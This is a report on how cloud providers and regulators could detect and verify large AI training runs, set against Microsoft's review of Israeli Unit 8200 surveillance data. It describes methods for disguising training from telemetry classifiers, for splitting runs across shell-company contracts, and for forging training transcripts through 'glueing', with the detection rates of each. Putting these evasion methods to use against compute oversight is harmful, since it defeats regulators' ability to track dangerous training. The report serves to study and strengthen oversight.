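The allegations about Unit 8200 drew on 11 sources and a set of leaked documents, which is rare for allegations about a cloud customer. The unit is large, and its project required daily contact with Microsoft's engineers. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, cites a Guardian estimate that Israeli intelligence units received 19,000 hours of engineering support, worth $10 million, during the war. Work on that scale produces many documents and witnesses, whereas a front company with eight employees that installs its own software would produce far fewer.

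Microsoft examined the same customer twice without reading its files, and found something only the second time, when it knew what to look for. By then, Covington was also leading the work and Microsoft had more reason to be thorough, so the allegation may not fully explain the different result. IHRB also argues that the first review cleared the company partly because the best-informed people told the reviewers the least. If so, a better-run first review might have found the storage without help from journalists. Even that would have been easier than starting from nothing, because the reviewers already knew which customer to examine.

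Later events at Microsoft Israel make it more plausible that staff held information back. In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the head of the subsidiary, Alon Haimovich, had left after global management investigated its work with the ministry. Microsoft France took over running the office. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), the investigators wanted to know whether the Israeli office had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. JNS reports that Microsoft declined to comment on the reported investigation. Microsoft's June summary does not mention the departures.

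Local staff may know a great deal about what a customer is doing and still have reasons not to pass it on. Some of the engineers on the Azure project had served in Unit 8200. Others may have held Israeli security clearances that limited what they could tell colleagues abroad. In June, Microsoft announced that it would review how it oversees such clearances outside the United States. The other reforms it announced include stricter checks before national-security contracts, regular reviews of how its policies apply as circumstances change, clearer guidance for employees, and a channel called Trusted Technology Review, through which staff can report concerns anonymously.

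The reporting channel would have been the most useful of these in 2022, because employees who worked with the unit could have reported the audio files before any journalist heard of them. But they might not have trusted it. Microsoft says that it protects staff who use the channel from retaliation, but by September 2025 more than a dozen employees had lost their jobs or been arrested after protests over the company's role in the war. Protesting is different from filing a confidential report, but a cautious engineer might still fear retaliation for filing one.

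### Reasons to look, and not to look

Microsoft had a financial reason not to investigate closely. In internal documents from 2023, it estimated that the partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. It also chose the lawyers for the review and decided what to publish.

By the summer of 2025, however, Microsoft also had reasons to investigate. Employees had disrupted its annual conference, and 60 investors had demanded a review of its controls, though their combined $80 million in shares was a tiny part of the company. Management was probably more worried that storing the data in the Netherlands exposed Microsoft to European law. Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 that European human rights laws could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel.

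The September finding is more credible than the one in May because it contradicted that earlier finding and put valuable business at risk. Commercial interest may still have influenced how widely Microsoft looked. Hossam Nasr, a dismissed employee who organises the campaign No Azure for Apartheid, called the decision an unprecedented win but objected that it affected only a few services to one unit, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*. Amnesty International also welcomed the decision and wanted Microsoft to examine all its contracts with Israel. The ministry's other units may have complied with the terms, but outsiders cannot check. In May 2026, EFF, Amnesty and three other organisations asked Microsoft to publish its findings.

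A regulator could investigate further than Microsoft did. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties has complained to Ireland's data-protection authority that Microsoft's processing of the recordings facilitated war crimes. European data-protection authorities can demand access to personal data, which Microsoft's lawyers chose not to read, but only if the data still exists.

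Some observers are uneasy about a company making such decisions at all. Berger (2025) argues in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* that cloud companies can restrain abusive surveillance when courts and ministries fail to, but might also shut down a lawful programme. Security agencies that fear this may stop using private clouds, and providers would then have no records to search when the next allegation came.

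### Where the data went

The unit did not wait for the review to finish. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* relays the Guardian's report that the Dutch data centre had held up to 8,000 terabytes of the unit's data, which the unit moved soon after the August article, possibly to Amazon. On a connection of 100 gigabits per second, this would take

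8,000 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ (100 × 10⁹ bits per second) = 640,000 seconds, or about a week

Microsoft cut off the services 50 days after the article appeared. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that this did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military, and officials told Israeli newspapers that the unit had backed up its data. These officials had an interest in playing down the loss. Israel Hayom (2025) reported that the unit had lost large-scale processing and AI analysis tools, and that moving to another provider would take time. Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the work to one of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

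Speed would be an even bigger problem with a training run. An archive is useful only while its owner can store and search it, so cutting off the service can at least interrupt its use. But the front company's 30-day training run would have ended almost three weeks before a 50-day investigation. On the same connection, a finished model of one terabyte could leave the data centre in 80 seconds. The provider could not take the model back, though it could still confirm what had happened, which would help prosecutors.

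A customer can also choose a provider that has less power to refuse. JNS reports that Israel's Defense Ministry has moved some of its cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google and probably wants a smaller Microsoft contract from the end of 2026. Amazon and Google supply the Israeli government under the Project Nimbus contract. EFF cites reports that they are not allowed to deny service to particular government bodies, including the military. +972 Magazine reported in late 2025 that the two companies had agreed to disregard their own terms of service.

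*The Cloud Behind the Genocide* (November 2026), whose title reflects a UN commission finding rejected by Israel, describes leaked documents about another military department. According to the documents, the department uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud for facial recognition in early 2024. It told Amazon in advance, so Amazon knew without having to investigate. But if the Nimbus terms are as reported and cover this work, Amazon could not have withdrawn the service even if it had concluded that the use broke its ordinary rules.

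## Telling AI training from other work by its resource use

Microsoft's reviewers could learn a good deal from bills because the Israeli defence ministry used ready-made services, such as storage and translation, that the bills listed by name. When a company rents GPUs and installs its own software, its bill shows little besides chip-hours. A provider that will not read the customer's code or data then has to infer from its own telemetry whether the chips are training a model.

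### What training looks like from outside

To train a language model, chips repeat one step many thousands of times. They run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), calculate how each parameter should change (the backward pass), combine their results over the network and update the parameters. Now and then they save a copy of the unfinished model. Running a finished model to answer questions (inference) needs only the forward pass, and the load rises and falls with demand.

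Heim and colleagues list most of the signals below as ways to tell such workloads apart.

| Signal | Typical of a large training run | What else can look like this |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Thousands of AI chips in one order | A popular chatbot |
| Connections | Fast links between all the machines | A weather simulation |
| Duration | Weeks with few breaks | A long simulation |
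| Power draw | High, with a regular dip at each update | Other work that repeats one step |
| Chip utilisation | Nearly constant | A chatbot that is always busy |
| Number format | 16 bits or fewer | Inference |
| Traffic between machines | Regular bursts as the chips combine results | A simulation split over many machines |
| Traffic with the internet | Little until the finished model leaves | Most work without live users |
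| Storage access | Steady reading, with large files saved at intervals | A simulation that saves its progress |

A provider has to combine several signals, because each one also fits some other kind of work. A weather simulation, for example, resembles training on most signals but usually calculates with higher-precision numbers. The most direct evidence of training would be changes to the model's parameters in the chips' memory, since inference leaves them unchanged, but according to Heim and colleagues, providers cannot yet observe this. Chip utilisation is also hard to measure when customers rent bare metal, so in those cases the provider has to rely mainly on power use and network traffic.

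### How large the run could have been

Estimating how much computation a customer has used is easier than identifying its type. Heim and colleagues call this "compute accounting". It starts from the invoice and becomes more precise as the provider adds measurements. For the drug company's 30-day order of 1,000 H100s, the calculation might go as follows:

1. At peak speed, the chips could perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in the month. No training run on them can have been larger.
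2. Measurements show that they averaged 34 per cent of peak speed, which lowers the limit to 8.7 × 10²³.
3. Network records show two groups of 500 chips that never exchanged data. No single run can then have exceeded 4.4 × 10²³.
4. One group stopped training after 20 days and spent the rest of the month answering queries. Its training run used at most 2.9 × 10²³.

The last figure is still an upper limit, because it includes failed attempts and work the company had to repeat. The provider also has to choose the right measurement in the second step. The standard utilisation counter on Nvidia chips records the share of time a chip is doing anything at all, so it can read 100 per cent while the chip performs a third of the operations it could.

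Such estimates also depend on the assumed chip speed. Heim and colleagues write that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 per cent utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ operations. Their figure implies a peak speed of roughly 630 trillion operations per second per chip. At the 989 trillion used here, about 38,000 chips would be enough with the same utilisation and time. A regulator that wanted comparable reports from different providers would have to prescribe the speed for each chip and number format.

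### How a classifier learns

To identify the type of work, researchers train a classifier, a program that sorts workloads into categories. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, published an early public dataset for this purpose, along with their own first results. They proceeded in four steps:

1. **Labelled traces.** They ran 3,430 jobs on a supercomputer with Nvidia V100 chips and noted which neural network each job was training. Seven sensors on every GPU recorded utilisation, memory use, temperature and power. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the dataset contains more than 17,000 traces.
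2. **Features.** They cut one minute out of each trace, which gave 540 readings from each of the seven sensors, or 3,780 numbers. In their most successful method, they reduced these to 28 numbers describing how much each sensor's readings varied and which sensors rose and fell together.
3. **Model.** They used 80 per cent of the traces to train several kinds of classifier. The best was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the features and then vote.
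4. **Error rate.** They tested the classifier on the remaining traces. It picked the right one of 26 network designs 93 per cent of the time if the minute came from the middle of the job, but only 82 per cent of the time if it came from the start, perhaps because many jobs begin by loading data in much the same way.

Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised the accuracy above 95 per cent by summarising each trace from beginning to end. Every job in their labelled data was AI training, so the classifier only had to tell one network from another. The result does not show how often it would mistake other work, such as a weather simulation, for training. Work on AI regulation now routinely cites the figure, but its meaning has shifted. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, presents it as the accuracy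 of "identifying AI training".

The test was probably also easier than it looks. Weiss and colleagues split the traces at random, so the classifier could be trained on one GPU's trace and tested on another's from the same job, and no one was trying to disguise what the jobs were.

Heim and colleagues also drew on research from outside AI. For *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), Copos and Peisert put a single power sensor on a rack of 36 machines without GPUs at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and tried to recognise 12 scientific programs from its readings. Scientists applying for time on such machines usually have to list the programs they expect to run, but some break the rules, like the researchers caught mining cryptocurrency on a US government-funded supercomputer in 2014. At best, the classifier found 95 per cent of a program's runs (recall), and 97 per cent of its identifications were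 correct (precision). The study explicitly excluded users who try to avoid detection.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues concluded from this research that providers could probably recognise very large training runs. They added that researchers had produced most of the data themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and that real customers' work would vary more.

### Tests with disguised training

Two teams tested current chips in 2026, and both disguised some of the training they ran. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200. Once a second, they read nine standard counters, including power, temperature and memory use. They trained a model in 867 of the runs and disguised 421 of those. In another 352 they ran a finished model, and in the remaining 185 they did something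 else, such as simulating physics, rendering video or mining cryptocurrency.

The classifier was used only to detect whether a chip was training a model. Across the whole collection, it was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It correctly identified 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work. On undisguised work, its accuracy was always above 99 per cent when Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight of the nine chip models and tested it on the ninth.

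The classifier was less accurate on disguises it had not seen before. When Rahman and Tajdari withheld one family of disguises from the classifier and then tested it on that family, its average accuracy was about 92 per cent. It recognised only 43 to 87 per cent of the training hidden by disguises designed with inside knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Once it had examples of those disguises to learn from, it recognised them all.

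Rahman and Tajdari expect the defender to have the advantage because a customer can spread training's energy use over a longer period but cannot avoid it. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it. The physics is sound, but the provider doesn't know how much text the customer has processed, so it can't calculate the energy used per unit of text. It has to rely on the pattern of energy use, which a customer can alter to some extent.

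Training on several GPUs was easier to detect, because the chips have to exchange results. The classifier recognised at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised training that used more than one GPU. But the largest machines in the test had eight GPUs, and a run big enough to interest a regulator uses thousands. The extra traffic between chips should make such a run easier to detect, but this experiment could not test that.

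Whoever controls the software that reads the counters can report false numbers or replay the readings from an innocent job. This matters most when the company that owns the machines is under suspicion. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the counters by clamping a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. The probe took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

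Researchers recorded 930 traces of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including an idle chip. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and everything else with 97 per cent accuracy, even though the test used language models it had not seen before. The parameter update was the most revealing part of training, because the chip is then moving data rather than calculating and draws less power. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent when the classifier used only one reading in every 256, so a much slower probe might be enough.

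Gargiulo and Kulp then added 680 traces of training disguised in four ways. They tested a classifier on each disguise after giving it examples of only the other three. It recognised at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 per cent. They designed that rule after seeing which disguise had worked, so a customer with a new disguise might still evade detection more often.

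The experiment was also simpler than real workloads. The recordings labelled "inference" contained forward passes but no text generation, which is most of what a chatbot does. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, but a single update in a very large run can take longer than five seconds, so an inspector would need longer recordings. The inspector would also need permission to attach a probe and a way to ensure that nobody moved it.

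*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) proposes timing and memory measurements for cases where neither the chip nor its host computer can be trusted. The measurements indicate whether a GPU is really working, which is less than a classifier is meant to establish, but they may be harder to fake.

More detailed measurements also weaken the claim that telemetry protects customers' secrets. Nine readings a second reveal little about a model, but Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals to reconstruct a neural network's design, its parameters and even text that users had entered. A provider that recorded power millions of times a second would therefore have to guard the recordings almost as carefully as the customer's own files.

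### Ten thousand jobs

Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms if the work it looks for is rare. Imagine a provider that runs 10,000 large jobs in a year, of which 50 are training runs it must report. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest:

| | Jobs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable | 50 | 0.95 × 50 ≈ 47 |
| Not reportable | 9,950 | 0.02 × 9,950 = 199 |
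| Total | 10,000 | about 246 |

Only about 19 per cent of the flagged jobs are reportable. That share would fall below 9 per cent if the classifier wrongly flagged 5 per cent, an error rate that Heim and colleagues warn may already be too high in practice.

Published accuracy figures don't show this problem because researchers test on samples with a large share of the work they want to detect. In Rahman and Tajdari's collection, 62 per cent of the runs were training, and about 97 per cent of the classifier's alarms were correct. If only 50 in 10,000 jobs were relevant and the error rates stayed the same, about 14 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

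A flag therefore justifies asking a customer questions, but not cutting it off or accusing it of anything. If each of the 246 cases took two working days, reviewing them all would take one employee 492 working days, or more than two years. It would make sense for the provider to start with quick checks, such as comparing the flag with the invoice and the customer's stated plans. The provider could then ask the customer for an explanation and, in the few cases still in doubt, for training records or an inspection by an outside engineer.

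The order of the checks greatly affects what share of the flags are correct. Suppose the invoices show that 9,000 of the jobs were too small to be reportable, whatever they were computing. The classifier then has to examine only the other 1,000, and it wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 950 innocent ones, or 19. Together with the 47 real cases it catches, that makes about 66 flags, of which 71 per cent are correct. The share rises because the classifier examines far fewer innocent jobs, even though its error rates are unchanged.

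Two or three reportable runs would still go unflagged, and random checks would be unlikely to find them. An inspector who picked 100 of the unflagged jobs from the original 10,000 would have less than a 3 per cent chance of including one. The provider could lower the score at which the classifier raises an alarm, but this would produce more false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms, and a cloud company to accept more missed runs instead, since it has to explain each false alarm to a paying customer.

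### Several providers

Excluding small jobs gives customers a reason to split up large ones. A developer could divide a run of 10²⁶ operations among twelve providers, each handling about 8 × 10²⁴, far below the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. The pieces could run one after another or at the same time.

Heim and colleagues considered splitting a run across providers difficult for the largest models, because few providers have enough chips and a developer would need more than ten of them to stay well below the threshold. The technical obstacles have since shrunk. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that newer training methods need much less communication between sites, which makes splitting a run significantly more feasible. A provider might notice how much data leaves its machines and which addresses it goes to, but would find this traffic hard to interpret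 without information from the other providers.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes that providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using an identifier in place of each customer's name. In the example, the central body would find twelve entries with the same identifier and add them up to get a total of 10²⁶. Seferis and Fist expect secret training to remain possible, but they want to slow it down so much that a run takes three years or more, by which time other models will have overtaken the result.

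The proposal assumes that fewer than ten companies can host the largest runs, that each provider knows its customers, and that governments or companies will agree to share the reports. Providers must also be able to classify workloads first, because otherwise the central body would include weather forecasting and film rendering in its totals.

The assumption about customers is the most fragile. If the developer signed the twelve contracts through twelve shell companies, the reports would carry twelve different customer identifiers. The central body could still look for connections, such as clusters that exchange data, or a large file that leaves one provider shortly before a file of the same size arrives at another. But it could add up the entries with confidence only if someone had identified the common owner.

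Few companies can host a run of 10²⁶ operations, but many can rent out 1,000 H100s. Pooled reporting would therefore work better for frontier developers, who are easy to identify anyway, than for customers the size of the front company.

### What a disguise costs

Disguising a training run slows it down. The models Gargiulo and Kulp list lost between 28 and 69 per cent of their normal training speed under the pair's four disguises. Rahman and Tajdari consider such losses unaffordable at the scale of frontier models, which is plausible for a developer whose chips already cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

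If the front company's training slowed down by as much as in the experiment, the work in its $1.44 million order would cost between $2 million and $4.7 million, which a military client might consider a reasonable price for secrecy. The cost of evasion is therefore a stronger deterrent for large commercial developers than for a small customer for whom discovery would be a disaster.

Providers can respond by collecting examples of new disguises, as both teams did. They would have to keep doing so, because training methods and chips also change, and a classifier trained on last year's patterns will gradually become less reliable even if nobody disguises their work.

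### When training contains inference

Some training looks like inference even when no one is trying to disguise it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, another program scores the attempt, and the developer's software then adjusts the model to make good attempts more likely. The chips may spend most of their time generating attempts, which is inference, and relatively little updating the model. Ansari warns that the signatures of training and inference may converge.

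If 700 of the front company's 1,000 GPUs generate attempts and the other 300 update the model, a classifier that examines each chip separately could correctly label 70 per cent of them as running inference. If all the chips worked at 34 per cent of peak speed, the company's training would come to 2.6 × 10²³ operations without the attempts and 8.7 × 10²³ with them. The law has to specify whether generating attempts counts as training.

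A provider could look at the whole cluster instead of individual chips. In reinforcement learning, the chips that update the model must regularly send new parameters to the chips that generate its outputs. Running a finished chatbot doesn't require this traffic. The traffic seems a promising signal, but the two experiments from 2026 offer little evidence on how well it would work. Rahman and Tajdari do not list reinforcement learning among their categories of training, and Gargiulo and Kulp measured only one chip.

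### Declarations that telemetry can test

A provider can also ask its customers what they are running. Their answers make classification easier, because the provider only has to check whether its measurements fit the declared workload instead of identifying the workload from all the possibilities. Under the method Heim and colleagues propose, the provider first has to identify which of its hardware could train a frontier model efficiently, collect labelled measurements on that hardware and test its classifier. It then investigates if a customer's declaration and telemetry disagree or the classifier is uncertain.

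The declaration has to be specific. "AI research" would fit almost any measurement. A useful form would ask for the type of work, the number of chips, the dates, the size of the model and the amount of data. The front company might declare that it is training a language model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb from the fine-tuning example, this takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

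Measured usage of 8.7 × 10²³ operations would fit the company's declaration well. If the company had declared a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of data, it would have needed only a tenth of the computation, and the provider could ask what the rest was for.

A declaration is also useful if it turns out to be false, because a contract can make a false statement grounds for suspension, while an unusual pattern of power use breaks no rule in itself. The provider would then only have to prove that the customer was not doing what it had declared, which is much easier to establish from telemetry than what the customer was really doing. Such a clause also gives the customer a reason to explain any discrepancy promptly.

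Declarations should also reduce false alarms, since a physics institute that declares a simulation needs no further attention if its measured resource use fits one. But a dishonest customer can make a false declaration that matches the measurements, for example by declaring a different model of the same size as the one it is secretly training.

### The same computation for another client

Now give the provider a perfect classifier, one that no disguise can fool and that reports the design of the model as well as its size. For the three customers, it might return the following:

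| | Drug company | Retailer | Front company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Training | Training | Training |
| Computation | 8.7 × 10²³ operations | 8.7 × 10²³ operations | 8.7 × 10²³ operations |
| Type of model | Protein model | Recommender | Language model |
| Matches the declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The retailer's result would support its claim to the exemption for recommenders, and the drug company's result fits its business. The front company's result is also accurate, and it isn't suspicious, because training language models is an ordinary commercial activity.

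A fourth customer, a software firm, trains a language model for hospital clerks using the same program, text and number of chips as the front company. The two computations are identical, so every measurement of power, traffic or utilisation can be identical too, and no classifier could tell them apart. Even hardware that signed an accurate statement about the code and data would produce the same statement for both.

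The customers differ only in that one gives the finished model to a hospital and the other gives it to an arms manufacturer. To learn that, a provider would have to ask for their contracts. Telemetry can help the provider decide which customers to ask. It could narrow the list to perhaps a few dozen customers training a language model of that size, but the list would include both the front company and the hospital's supplier.

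## Attested hardware and proofs of training

A provider that judges a workload by its power draw and network traffic can only infer what the chips are doing. The customer could instead supply proof in two main ways. With attestation, the chip signs a statement about the software it is running. Alternatively, the developer can keep a detailed record of the training run, and an inspector can repeat parts of the run to check the record. Both methods test a specific claim, such as that a company trained a 70-billion-parameter model on a particular set of texts.

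### How a chip vouches for its software

Attestation is part of confidential computing, which manufacturers developed to protect customers from their cloud providers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that a model's weights and data are normally unencrypted in a server's memory, where anyone with enough control over the machine can read them. In confidential mode, the hardware encrypts them with keys that the provider's software never receives, and detects attempts to alter them.

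A customer far away cannot see whether a machine is really in this mode, so the machine has to prove it. The order of steps varies between manufacturers. Combining the descriptions by Asad and Grunseid and in *EnclaveX* (2026), the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret root key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures.
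2. When the machine starts, the hardware measures the software it loads by calculating a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the software changes.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The chip puts the hash and the random number into a report and signs it with a key that traces back to the root key.
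5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with an expected value, which it has calculated from its own copy of the software.
6. If everything matches, the customer releases the key that decrypts its data.

A matching hash proves that the machine started the program the verifier expected, but not that the program is harmless. The measurement covers only the software loaded at launch, so a general training program has the same hash whether the customer later gives it protein sequences or military reports. To cover the data too, the program must hash every file it reads and include those hashes in a signed record.

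*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "workload certificate" for a record that would tie a finished model to the code and data that produced it. According to the paper, developers have already released a limited open-source version.

### Hidden from the provider, visible to an outsider

Confidential computing lets a cloud provider see less of what its customers are doing. If the front company from the earlier example turns it on, the provider's staff cannot read the company's code or text. Nvidia's confidential mode also disables detailed profiling tools, because precise timings could leak secrets. The provider can still see its invoices, the power draw and the volume of traffic.

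An outsider who has never entered the building can learn that a particular program ran there if somebody passes on the signed report. In ordinary commercial use, the customer uses the report to check the provider and has no reason to send it to anyone else. For oversight, a regulator or the provider would have to require the customer, as a condition of the rental, to run an agreed program and hand over the report.

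The agreed program could also test the customer's model or data. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a developer supplies its encrypted model, a verifier supplies its encrypted test questions, and only a result such as "pass" or "fail" leaves the machine. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic, an AI company, and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

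The Chinese retailer could use the same arrangement to support its claim to the US exemption for recommenders. An agreed program would check that every training record is a click, a purchase or a product description, and that the finished model produces only catalogue numbers. This would be much better evidence than network traffic patterns. But a retailer that trained a language model on the same chips at night could withhold the certificates for that work.

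Baker and colleagues suggest that chips keep a secure count of the certificates they issue, or that each certificate include the amount of computation it covers. Over 90 days, 1,000 GPUs provide 2.16 million GPU-hours. If the retailer rented them out for eight hours every night, accurate certificates for its own use would cover at most 1.44 million. The retailer would have to show that the chips had been idle for the remaining 720,000 GPU-hours.

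### What it costs and how it can fail

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Answering queries with a finished model was 1 to 3 per cent slower on a well-configured system and 30 to 40 per cent slower on a badly configured one. Training took about 10 to 13 per cent longer at 16 bits and 24 per cent longer at 8 bits. The extra time went into encrypting the traffic between chips, while the arithmetic did not slow down. An increase of 10 to 13 per cent would add about $144,000 to $187,000 to the front company's $1.44 million order.

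Asad and Grunseid tested only one such server, but the front company's 1,000 GPUs would fill 125. Confidential mode currently blocks the direct route by which GPUs in different servers exchange data, so the data has to pass through the servers' main processors. Nobody has published how much this slows a large run. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concluded in April that attestation rooted in hardware did not yet exist at the scale of frontier training.

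The benchmark measured speed and did not test security. Baker and colleagues are less confident about security. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the hardware protections of leading companies, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's technologies for confidential computing and roots of trust. Chip companies rarely ask leading outside experts to attack their designs. The companies can fix some flaws with software updates but cannot change the silicon after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

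Oversight also demands more of the hardware than ordinary commercial use does, because a company that trains models in its own data centre has the chips to itself for years and has a reason to forge the report. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation, but points out that most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector could find. Ansari likewise argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as international nuclear inspections do, because preventing it entirely is unrealistic. Both approaches require occasional physical inspection of the chips.

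### Snapshots and transcripts

Shavit's design uses such visits to find out what the chips have been training. At random moments, software built into the chip briefly stops the work, copies the model weights in the chip's memory to storage and records a hash of them. A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot contains only a slice of it. But a slice consists of millions of numbers, and a different training run is extremely unlikely to produce the same ones.

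The developer keeps a training transcript containing the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, the random numbers that started the process, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the unfinished model saved at regular intervals. When an inspector finds a snapshot's hash on a chip, the developer must produce a transcript of the training that led to that snapshot.

The inspector only needs to examine a random sample of chips. Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, so about 95 per cent of the chips in a 30-day run would hold at least one. If the front company rents 1,000 of a data centre's 10,000 GPUs, an inspector who examines 24 of the 10,000 at random has a 90 per cent chance of finding a snapshot of the company's model.

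Small runs are much harder to find in a large stock of chips. By Shavit's calculation, an inspector responsible for 100,000 H100s would need to examine about 60 chips a year to catch a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations with 90 per cent probability. To catch a run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations, somewhat smaller than the front company's, the inspector would need to examine about 13,300 chips a year if the chips ran at full speed.

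Next, the inspector must check whether the transcript is true. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so Shavit adopts an earlier method called proof of learning. The inspector loads one checkpoint, trains it on the data the transcript lists for the next segment, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The two will not match exactly, because different chips round numbers differently. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a calculation that yields 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. Such differences accumulate over a full training run and change the final weights, so comparing hashes of the finished models is useless. The differences stay small over a short segment, so the inspector can accept a mismatch within a set tolerance.

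Running a finished model is easier to repeat than training one. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that an auditor can reproduce a model's outputs to the last bit on Nvidia hardware if the software avoids one class of operations and the operator records the chip type, weights, software versions and how it divided the work among the chips.

### How many segments to check

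As with a random sample of serial numbers, the inspector's chance of catching a false transcript depends on the share of segments that are false, f, and the number checked, k. Each check misses with probability 1 − f, so all k miss with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Imagine that the front company's transcript has 1,000 segments and that in 100 of them the company trained on text it did not declare. If the inspector repeats 22 segments, the chance of catching it is

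1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90 per cent

Repeating 22 segments takes 2.2 per cent of the original computation, or about $32,000 for this order. If only ten segments are false, the same 22 checks catch the company just 20 per cent of the time:

| False segments | 10 checks | 22 checks | 230 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 65% | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| 1 of 1,000 | 1% | 2% | 21% |

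(The formula allows for the inspector drawing the same segment twice. Without repeats, the chance of detection is slightly higher.) A few spot checks will therefore probably catch a transcript that is false in many places, but they can easily miss one that is false in only a few.

The calculation also assumes that the developer cannot know in advance which segments the inspector will choose. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) ensure this by having the developer publish a hash of its checkpoints after each pass through the data. A random number generated after the hash is published then determines which segments to check.

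In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the detection rate for fabricated segments roughly matched the formula, though their largest models had 500,000 parameters, compared with the front company's 70 billion. They also tried to detect fabricated runs from statistics alone, without repeating any training. Every detector they tested failed when a forger copied the statistics of a genuine run.

### Making a false transcript hard to write

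A developer can also forge a training record in which nearly every segment is genuine. In a "glueing" attack, the developer joins the first half of an innocent run to the second half of another run whose early training used secret data. Only the segment at the join would fail when the inspector repeats it. If the inspector checked 22 of 1,000 segments, the developer would escape detection 98 per cent of the time.

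Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment. One relies on a model's short-term memory of its training data. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. The inspector can test 1 per cent of the declared data against nearby checkpoints to see whether the model trained on that data at that point. After a join, the model shows no memory of the earlier segments.

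In their other defence, the developer calculates a hash of the entire dataset, which determines both the model's random starting weights and the order of the training texts. Changing a single character changes the order completely. A forger therefore cannot choose texts one by one to steer an innocent-looking run towards a model that already exists.

Together these tests add about 1.3 per cent to the cost of training. Choi and colleagues tried them on a 124-million-parameter language model they had trained themselves, and tested the memory effect on published models with up to a billion parameters. The effect became clearer as the models grew, which suggests it may also appear in larger ones.

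They also describe what the tests miss. An inspector cannot test whether a model has memorised a text that nobody has declared. Repeating a segment of training exposes extra data, even when a developer has added only 5 per cent program code to ordinary text, but the inspector has to pick the right segment, so a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments would escape detection. The method also fails for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its data during training and nobody can fix the order beforehand. This is a serious limitation because developers now use reinforcement learning widely.

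*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a larger prototype, which runs a recording program alongside training. After every update, the program adds a signed fingerprint of the weights and data to a chain of records. It also repeats a few randomly chosen updates to check them. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, it made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. A verifier with access to the model and its data can check whether a particular text was present in or absent from the training data.

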